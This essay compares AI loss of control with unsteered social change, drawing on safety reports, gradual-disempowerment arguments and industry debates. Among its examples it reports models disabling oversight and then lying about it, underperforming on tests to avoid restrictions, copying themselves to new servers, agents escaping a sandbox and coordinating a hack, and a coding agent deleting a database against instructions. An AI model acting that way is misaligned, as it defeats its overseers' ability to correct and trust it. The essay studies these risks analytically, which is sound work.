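Compared with the Montreal Protocol, the proposal is at an early stage. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Companies also have no substitute that would let them give up advanced AI without losing much. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Competitors have so far agreed that they should have a common goal, but not on what it should be.

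They have made more progress on detecting cheating. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. AI Impacts has pointed out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine, and this access could help with that problem. But the evaluators would need Anthropic's invitation, while atmospheric scientists could find CFC-11 without anyone's permission.

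Agreements between companies also face a legal obstacle, antitrust law, that treaties between states do not. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

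The suit shows that laws protecting customers from cartels can make it risky for companies to get out of a race together, even if they want to, though it doesn't prove that the companies agreed on anything. In November, Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had filed a suit with the opposite aim, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. If they won, the court would impose a limit that the companies have not managed to agree on. For now, both suits are only attempts at control.

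A law could solve part of the coordination problem, because companies that obeyed it would not need a private agreement with their competitors. Amodei has proposed principles for such a law, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the work of improving itself. An American law would not bind developers in China, though, unless the two governments agreed to a treaty or some other bargain.

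## How losing control to AI differs from never having had control

People who worry about losing control of AI think a capable AI system might try to stop governments from restricting it, because it could have goals that it would fail to reach if people switched it off. Governments did not face this risk when they restricted CFCs, which are chemicals and have no goals.

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Much of this definition also fits farming a thousand years ago. Nobody controlled farming as a whole, and most societies could not have gone back to foraging without mass starvation. But farming had no aims of its own and could not act to stop people from giving it up, whereas an AI system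 might.

### What counts as losing control

The 2025 edition of the same report counted a situation as loss of control only if people had "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a situation counted if recovery was possible but very expensive. The report's 2026 edition counts such situations.

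Definitions of AI loss of control differ enough that people can disagree about whether it has already happened. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that this could cover a recent case in which an AI coding system wiped a production database even though its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. Control was easy to regain, so the case doesn't meet the stricter definition.

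They propose sorting cases by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage, which ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. They call an event that does less than about $1.4 billion of damage a "deviation", and human extinction "strict" loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control lies between the two and is difficult but possible to contain. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction, and all 12 did too much damage to count as deviations.

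Persistence is hard to estimate in dollars, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. Their graph therefore can't show a loss that is mild but permanent. This makes it less useful for comparing AI with farming or the car, whose effects built up gradually, without any single disaster, and became hard to reverse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats reversibility separately, distinguishing losses that people could undo at great cost from losses they could never undo. A permanent loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone.

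### From an unintended goal to a lasting loss

In the usual account, a capable AI system first acquires a goal that nobody intended. This can happen when developers reward a model for behaviour that only approximates what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

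The system must then be able to act on its unintended goal. How much harm it could do depends on whether it works with something important, such as a power grid, and on what its operators allow it to do. A customer service chatbot and an agent that runs cloud servers might have the same goal, but the agent would have far more ways to pursue it.

Next, the system evades correction. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about having done so. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. These results show that models can undermine oversight, but results obtained with instructions as strong as "at all costs" are weaker evidence of what models would do in ordinary use.

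Finally, people fail to recover control. To prevent recovery, a system would probably have to survive attempts to shut it down, for example by copying itself to computers that its developers don't control. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control, though the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents later used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that fell well short of a lasting loss of control.

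All four steps have to happen, so reliably blocking any one of them would prevent the outcome. Some experts therefore consider the outcome implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. But the steps aren't independent, since a system that is good at planning would probably also be better at hiding its goals and surviving a shutdown. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now regularly detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to find out which steps they can carry out.

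Loss of control can also start without misalignment. Someone might instruct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice, or because they believe AI should be free of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also lists cases where people deliberately release AI agents or passively hand over control.

### Noise and rival aims

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI systems that managed food deliveries all failed at once, people would lose control over whether they ate, but no machine would be in charge of the food supply. Most definitions of AI loss of control concern control over the AI. Chin and colleagues are more interested in control over the things people care about, such as food and friendships, and note that it isn't always clear how losing control over AI would lead to losing control over those things.

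Katja Grace distinguishes two ways of losing control. She pictures the world as people pursuing goals with varying amounts of influence, plus a lot of noise that interferes with them. People can lose control because the noise overwhelms their efforts, for instance when nobody understands what is going on and most of what happens is unintended. They can also lose it because effort towards their goals becomes a small share of all the goal-directed effort in the world. She compares the first to losing control of your life by being disorganised, and the second to losing it by selling your time to an employer.

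The table gives invented figures for how much of what happens is due to human aims, AI aims and noise.

| | Human aims | AI aims | Noise | Human share of goal-directed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 10% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| AI systems fail and cause disruption | 5% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| AI systems pursue their own goals | 20% | 70% | 10% | 22% |

In the last row, human aims account for twice as much of what happens as in the world without AI, because there is less noise. But people have gone from being the only ones with goals to being a minority. This is an improvement if all that matters is whether people get their way more often than before, but someone concerned with who will decide the future would call it a disaster. Grace thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom has the shrinking human share in mind when he warns about AI, though she isn't sure.

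She concedes that people already lack control because of noise. She doesn't think it matters whether a central planner or millions of separate people make the decisions, because humans are deciding either way. This is reasonable as a measure of total human influence but less convincing as an account of control, because millions of people can each make their own decisions and together produce an outcome that no human wanted.

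Competition is also hard to classify as noise. The two societies that both raise armies know what they are doing, and an observer could predict the result. Their efforts fail because they cancel each other out. Reducing noise would not help, and better intelligence about each other's armies might even make them respond faster.

### Three clearer versions of the worry

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thinks it is ambiguous what people mean when they worry about humanity losing control of its future, because no generation has really chosen the future so far. He suggests three worries they might have instead if AI goes badly:

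- Even the most powerful people may have unusually little influence over the world or their own lives.
- Future people may be unusually dissatisfied, because the world meets fewer of their preferences.
- Humanity may miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating well and then making some of its choices permanent.

Garfinkel's main point is that all of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. Suppose every government had a perfectly obedient AI adviser, and the advisers all recommended the same ruthless policies because any country that rejected those policies would fall behind. Presidents would then have very little choice. People could be dissatisfied with such a world even though no machine had disobeyed anyone. Garfinkel compares the missed opportunity to the Baruch Plan, which failed because of politics rather than how engineers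 had designed the bomb.

Of the three, powerful people losing their influence would be the clearest break with the past. Change that no one steered has never left everyone powerless, and evidence from leaders' deaths in office suggests that autocrats can alter a country's growth considerably.

Garfinkel also uses *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world without their knowledge, to distinguish individual from collective control. The people in the film may have no less control over the distant future than foragers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives.

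Garfinkel still thinks the results of AI could be much worse by present standards than those of farming were by the standards of foragers. He also sets aside scenarios in which AI quickly wipes out humanity, where the technical problem of alignment is clearly central. Under his argument, work on alignment is therefore still worthwhile, but people who thought alignment was nearly enough to secure humanity's future should put more value on work that helps people coordinate.

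### Losing the chance of control

One reply to Garfinkel is that humanity could lose the potential for control, just as a child who has never driven a car can lose the chance to drive one. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody chose farming, as long as people might someday learn to choose such changes and a misaligned AI would prevent them from ever doing so.

How much people would lose to a misaligned AI depends on their potential to control social change. The Montreal Protocol shows that nearly all governments can together set a goal and reach it when each gains little by refusing to cooperate. But if Hanson is right that people can barely coordinate over long distances and times, a misaligned AI would destroy a potential for control that people were unlikely to have used.

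A stronger version of the reply is that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so shaping that transition is humanity's first and last chance to gain control. This is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one chance among several. Its defenders answer that most work on AI risk should perhaps assume it anyway, because it would matter so much if it were true.

Whether this is a good bet depends on the probabilities. Suppose that if people missed the chance to take control during the transition to AI, they would have five later chances, each with a 20% probability of success. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so failing with AI instead of succeeding lowers the chance of ever gaining control by 33 percentage points. If the bold claim is true and there are no later chances, failing lowers it by 100 points, so success with AI matters about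 three times as much. But someone who gives the claim a 10% probability would expect 10 points of the benefit to come from the case where it is true and about 29 from the case where it is false. The two are roughly equal when the claim has a probability of 25%. Below that, it makes little sense to plan mainly for the last-chance case, unless the same work helps in both.

Taking control is also good only if the people who take it choose well. If Europe's rulers in 1700 had been able to make the world's institutions permanent, they would probably have included slavery. People today may have their own blind spots, so it could turn out to be lucky if they miss the chance to make their values permanent. Losing control to misaligned AI would be a poor way to avoid this mistake, because the AI could make its own goals permanent instead.

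### Whether fear of AI is fear of change

Hanson goes further than Garfinkel and doubts that AI is the real issue. He wrote *AI fear is mostly fear of future* soon after ChatGPT had made many people picture a future full of AI. In it, he argued that humanity's descendants were never going to share its values. He assumed that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy for the last hundred thousand years, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

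At 50 times the current pace, a society would go through 1,000 years of change in 20 years. People might live to see more powerful descendants with strange values. Hanson calls these descendants "unaligned" too, and asks whether it can matter so much that some future minds will be made of metal instead of flesh. He says most people would probably have voted against most historical changes if they had understood them in advance, and he fears they will now vote to stop AI and then whatever comes next. In a passage reproduced in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compares worries about AI to worries about immigrants and rebellious young people, and concludes that the issue is "much more about change in general than about AI in particular."

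One of Hanson's readers objected that many of the people most worried about AI, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, are enthusiastic about new technology in general. They fear that AI will do to humans what humans have done to many less intelligent species. This is a good reply to the psychological part of Hanson's argument, because a person who welcomes nuclear power and genetic engineering but fears advanced AI probably doesn't fear change in general.

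It doesn't answer his question of why unaligned machines are worse than unaligned descendants. Garfinkel and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, have both given the main answer, which is that human biology limits how far human values can drift. People in every society are born with much the same brains, which make some values much easier to adopt than others. AI systems need not have the same limits.

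A simple model shows why this could matter. Suppose that values lie along a line and that each generation moves them one unit at random in either direction. They will typically be 10 units from where they started after 100 generations and 20 units away after 400, and there is no limit to how far they can go. Now suppose that human nature also pulls values back by a fraction *k* of their distance from the starting point in each generation. However many generations pass, the typical distance will not exceed

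1/√(1 − (1 − *k*)²).

This is about 2.3 units if *k* is 10%, and about 7 if *k* is only 1%. So even a weak pull eventually makes an enormous difference, though it takes longer. If change became fifty times as fast, people could come to hold strange values well within a lifetime.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of *k*. Hanson sees no obvious limit to how far human values can drift, and the history of slavery shows that people can regard very different things as normal. But nearly every known society has expected parents to look after their children and has punished murder within the group. People might, however, weaken the pull of biology by editing their genes.

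It is also uncertain whether AI systems have a similar pull towards human values. Hanson accepts that AI could in principle have any values, but expects that in practice it will take over social roles that people once filled and have to fit in with human customs. Critics reply that a software update could change an AI's values overnight. But an update could also correct an AI's values just as quickly, and people can't correct their descendants' values that way. The ability to change an AI's values is dangerous mainly when people can no longer decide which updates to make, which is the situation that the definitions of AI loss of control describe.

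Hanson recognises that a sudden takeover by one AI would be much faster than ordinary cultural change, and that a single AI would be less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of people it no longer needed. He thinks this scenario is very unlikely, partly because owners who test and monitor a valuable AI would notice a radical change in its goals. But models can now often tell when they are being tested, which weakens that reason.

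Even if all of Hanson's factual claims are true, they don't show that people should worry less about AI. Someone who learned that their descendants would have terrible values with or without AI might reasonably worry about both. Hanson later proposed ways to steer culture deliberately, which suggests he has come to think at least some drift is worth resisting.

### How the two accounts compare

| | Unsteered change | AI loss of control |
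|---|---|---|
| Who or what steers | Nobody steers the whole, though many people steer small parts | AI systems, or nobody if they only cause disruption |
| Whose goals the result serves | Many people's in part, and often nobody's in full | The AI systems' goals, which may leave no room for people |
| Would aligned AI help? | Only if people also coordinate | Yes, though malfunctions and misuse would remain |
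| Reversibility | Often slow and costly, but people can still try | Extremely costly or impossible, and AI systems may resist |
| Remedy | Treaties, laws and other ways of acting together | Alignment, oversight and limits on what AI systems can do |

The difference in reversibility is partly one of degree. Companies and officials also resist change, as IG Farben did when it found a government to support its production of petrol from coal. But voters can remove officials, courts can fine companies, and the people involved eventually retire. A capable AI system might have none of these weaknesses, and it could learn from every attempt to stop it.

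Competition among early societies and the training of an AI model both reward a poor substitute for what people want. Competition rewarded food per acre instead of health, much as a badly designed training process can reward convincing answers instead of correct ones. But a misaligned AI system might notice that people are negotiating a treaty and try to prevent it, which competition can't do. If the system succeeded in taking over, it would be steering the future, which no one had done before.

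Aligned AI could make uncontrolled social change better or worse. It might help governments foresee a technology's effects or check that others are obeying a treaty. It could also do what the commanders of two rival armies ask and help each army find better ways to beat the other.

### How a race could end in lost control

The two accounts are compatible, because one can describe the cause and the other the result. Bengio and colleagues note that businesses and governments decide where to use AI based partly on the lasting advantage they expect from being early. Competition pushes them to give AI systems more access with fewer precautions, because safeguards take time and money.

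Suppose that ten companies can each earn an extra $1 billion by skipping a safeguard, and that each one that skips it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. If a company would bear $50 billion of that loss itself, its expected loss from skipping the safeguard is only $50 million, far less than the $1 billion it would gain. But each company that skips it costs the world an expected $10 billion. If all ten skip it, the chance of disaster is about 1%, a risk that no company wanted and that none could reduce by more than a tenth on its own.

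Stix and colleagues expect such pressures to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that even if researchers solved alignment, occasional malfunctions might still occur, so society would very likely face a threat of lost control eventually.

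This argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". If the chance of a serious trigger were a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it would approach certainty over longer periods. But if safety methods improved enough to halve the yearly chance every decade, the total chance wouldn't exceed about 18%, however long the vulnerable state lasted. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the risk, and we can't determine from a theoretical argument which of these paths is closer to the truth.

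They advise operators to keep the vulnerable state from turning into a loss of control by giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, considering how a failure could spread to other systems, and having an emergency plan ready. Each precaution is fairly simple for one company to take, but getting every company to keep taking them for decades is a coordination problem, like the older problem of keeping neighbouring states disarmed.

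A better method of alignment would not necessarily avoid this problem. If using it took almost no extra time or money, its inventors could publish it and competitors would have good reason to adopt it. But if it added six months to the training of each model, companies would have to agree to slow down, which they have so far failed to do.

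## How AI could weaken or strengthen human control without seizing it

Even obedient AI could leave people with less control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they depended on them as workers, audiences and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, much of the pressure to treat people well disappears. The usual accounts of losing control to AI involve a machine that resists being switched off, but people could lose control in this way without one.

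People can influence society explicitly, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence simply because others need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

### Workers, audiences and taxpayers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. So people do most of the work and buy most of what it produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them far fewer tasks to move to. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

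Replacing workers with AI could leave companies with poorer customers even if no manager wants that result. Suppose a company replaces 100 workers, who together earn $5 million a year, with AI that costs $1 million. It saves $4 million and loses only what those workers spent on its products, perhaps $5,000. If every company does the same, they will all have poorer customers unless the savings reach those customers in some other way.

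In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, so food becomes unaffordable even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

Culture has also depended on people, and this has limited how harmful a successful creed can be. A creed that required all its followers to starve would die out with them. But if AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread among those systems even if it harmed every human who adopted it.

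A small example of culture spreading from one AI model to another began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were enough to make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave like Sydney. People did much of the spreading, so the case is only weak evidence that culture could spread without them.

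Human culture could also become marginal while appearing to thrive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A harsh policy that cut wages by a tenth would cost it 9% of its revenue. If only 10% came from wages and the rest from AI companies, the same policy would cost it 1%. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated weapons might fire.

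States funded mainly by oil are the closest existing example of governments that depend less on their citizens. They often tax their citizens lightly and answer to them less. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes. Norway is weaker evidence about AI, because it still needs people to run its schools, hospitals and army.

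### How losses could spread

If one social system, such as the economy, stopped serving people, another might not be able to correct it. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, for instance, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people more dependent on the state just when the state needed them less. The system that needs correcting can also influence the ones meant to correct it, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to sway both governments and public attitudes.

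How far the damage would go depends on the strength of these links. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy. Each point lost there costs them *a* points in politics, because companies lobby, and each point lost in politics costs them another *b* points in the economy, because new laws favour the companies. Their total loss of economic influence is then

10/(1 − *ab*).

The total loss is about 13 points if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and about 53 if both are 0.9. If *ab* is 1 or more, the loss continues until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*. They could be negative if losing economic influence drove people to organise politically and win some of it back.

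### Unsteered change without a safeguard

Competition may have spread farming even though farmers ate worse than foragers. But farming needed people to do the work, so competition could not have spread a way of life that killed them all. This limited how badly people could fare. If AI did the farming, fighting and buying, competition could favour arrangements far worse for people. The process would otherwise resemble earlier social change that nobody steered.

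Kulveit and colleagues warn that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". For example, a company's AI could cut costs, a newspaper's AI could find stories that people click on, and a ministry's AI could collect more tax, all exactly as their users asked. The researchers conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent this drift, and that nobody yet has a plausible concrete plan for doing so.

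### Whether obedient AI would warn people

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) that people with obedient and highly capable AI could ask it where society was heading. A president with a truthful adviser of superhuman ability would learn that current policies were leading to disaster. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so not many people would have to agree to change course. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Because the change would be gradual, they would have time to respond.

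Davidson accepts that AI could take power away from most people, but he expects that power to go to a small elite. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, is far more pessimistic and, in a passage quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The two estimates aren't comparable, because Davidson assumes that researchers have solved alignment, and neither estimate comes from a calculation.

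Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, concedes part of Davidson's point. He expects AI agents aligned with a person or organisation to start working on the problem at some point for those they serve.

Other defenders of the argument ask whom a government's AI would obey. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. If it served the state as an institution, the president might end up merely approving its decisions. A warning from an AI might also be hard to act on. For example, the AI could tell a citizen that the country needed radical reform but decline to help bring down the government. A warning alone also would not get rival countries out of a prisoner's dilemma.

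Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its developer wants could take part in gradual disempowerment. One that pursued humanity's considered interests would presumably try to stop it, but such an AI is much harder to build.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so the companies stop offering frank ones. People come to believe that it is fine for AI to pursue its own goals, and anyone who wants to stay competitive must use systems that keep more than 99% of the value they create. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because customers will want truthful answers to questions they can check, and that honesty might carry over to questions they can't.

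### Whether owners and voters would keep their power

People who no longer earned wages could still own things. Davidson argues that if AI systems own nothing, all the income they generate goes to their human owners. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample to the idea that wealth preserves power, which they take from the writer Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson replies that owners could have AI invest for them. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' argument pointed out in 2025 that most Americans could not legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the AI's advice was. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so such barriers can be temporary, but new shareholders missed the company's earlier growth.

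Owners who supervise their AI closely may also earn less than owners who don't. Suppose each group starts with half of all wealth and reinvests everything. If supervision lowers the careful owners' growth by 2 percentage points a year, they will have about 27% of the wealth after 50 years; if it lowers growth by 10 points, they will have less than 1%. Davidson's complaint that the paper never specifies how strong the competition would be is therefore serious, because the strength of competition could determine whether careful owners still matter in two generations.

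Most people own little, so ownership alone would protect only a minority. Davidson suggests governments could use taxes on AI to give everyone investments and let them spend only the returns. That might work, but people would then rely heavily on the state to protect their property. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn more after losing them.

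Votes may be a more durable source of power than jobs. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that people can keep political power without a job, although retired people live in states that still depend on other people's work.

Formal power can also outlast real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the taxes or decide how the money is spent. Critics of this comparison note that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The example therefore doesn't show that people can lose power before anyone objects.

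### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to remain in charge because they expect AI's effects to take decades and existing institutions to be able to control it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species.

Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers develop a new method, companies build products with it, and people gradually adopt the products and change how they work. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, so a model can do very well on tests and still make a poor product. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect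 many people's work to shift towards supervising AI.

The evidence so far is mixed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. That is very fast adoption, but an AI developer is probably among the most eager users of AI. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on overall employment, and so far they have been right.

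A reply called *ai is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but rightly objects that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice and respond, but it doesn't by itself refute Kulveit and colleagues, who also describe a slow process. Their argument would fail if people remained necessary, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people will remain necessary as supervisors.

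*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to become good enough to replace people in nearly every role, though it doesn't require a sudden leap. If progress stalled before that point, workers and soldiers would keep some of their bargaining power.

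### How AI could help people steer

Some of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as better forecasting tools and AI delegates that bargain for people, could help keep people from losing control. They might also give people more control over social change than they have ever had.

Some writers on AI use the term "choice transition" for the point at which somebody could foresee the large forces that shape a society and decide which of them to allow. People can already carry out big projects, such as eradicating smallpox, but nobody in the 1870s was trying to bring about nuclear weapons and social media for their descendants. On this account, three barriers keep people from steering further ahead, and AI could lower at least two of them.

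People don't understand the long-term effects of what they do. Better AI could forecast those effects and compare plans, which would ease the Collingridge dilemma if the warnings came early enough.

People also find it hard to coordinate, partly because negotiation takes time and reveals secrets. Suppose two countries dispute a province, and each has hidden weapons that it can't show without helping its rival counter them. Each could send an AI negotiator that knew its secrets. The two negotiators could agree on a border, report only the result to their governments for approval, and then be deleted. AI inspectors could also check that a country was keeping to a treaty without revealing anything else they saw.

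Davidson describes an obstacle to this. Before trusting the other country's AI negotiator, a country would have to have its own AI inspect how that negotiator was trained. The other country would refuse, for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on what it learned, so neither side could establish the trust that inspection requires. Neutral inspectors might help, but the countries would first have to agree on who was neutral.

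The remaining barrier is that many people care little about the distant future. AI might make long-term consequences more vivid, but it can't easily make anyone care about them. People who do care may gain influence over time, because they are more likely to invest in shaping what later generations want. But competition could reduce their influence if companies and states that ignored the long term grew faster.

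Many groups with different aims could manage a choice transition together, without a world ruler, if they foresaw problems and agreed on how to avoid them. A democracy with well-informed voters might be one example. But AI could concentrate power. Elites would have less reason to share it with workers they no longer needed, one AI project might get far ahead of the rest, and a ruler with capable AI could run a country without deputies who might disobey. AI systems could also end up steering social change, with or without human consent.

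Whoever steered social change might be able to keep anyone else from taking over. C. S. Lewis described a version of this danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that if one generation gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, those descendants would be weaker, however powerful the machines they inherited. Every later generation could therefore lose control because one generation had succeeded in gaining it.

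### The dispute over handing power to AI

People might also give AI power on purpose. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a Harvard lecture against what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. He said people in the industry shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). When he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he added that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

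*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and thought it better than everyone dying. If enough developers believe AI rule is inevitable, that belief could help bring it about, as Dotson argues a similar belief did in American farming.

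Some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article on the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). The argument became public on 25 November. Its supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Likewise, they say, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control might be unethical.

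The report relied partly on unnamed sources, but it also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

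Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thought would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it do a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said it might be necessary to slow down or stop even for tasks if automation threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building its own successors without enough supervision.

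Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

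His distinction is consistent with some of those remarks, since an AI that prevents car crashes doesn't govern anybody. It fits less well with a 2024 essay in which he described an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. That is much closer to governing, but he offered it only as one possible future and said the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

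Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less than they seem to, because all their companies are automating increasingly complex work. It is harder to tell whether delegating many separate tasks could amount to delegating government itself. A parliament might ask AI to summarise the evidence, then to draft the bills and finally to recommend how to vote. It would delegate only one task at each stage, but its members might end up with little to do except approve the results.

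### When delegation keeps control

People can be in control without making every decision. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold decisions from aligned AI when it would make them better than people would, and that handing them over could increase people's effective control. That is right if people still choose the goal and the AI reaches it more reliably than they would.

But they must also be able to notice when the AI fails and take the job back. The table applies these conditions to Amodei's examples.

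| Decision given to AI | Who would set the goal | How people could notice a failure | What they would need to take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | The passenger | Crashes and wrong turns | People who can still drive |
| Designing a cancer drug | Doctors and researchers | Clinical trials | Chemists who can still do the work |
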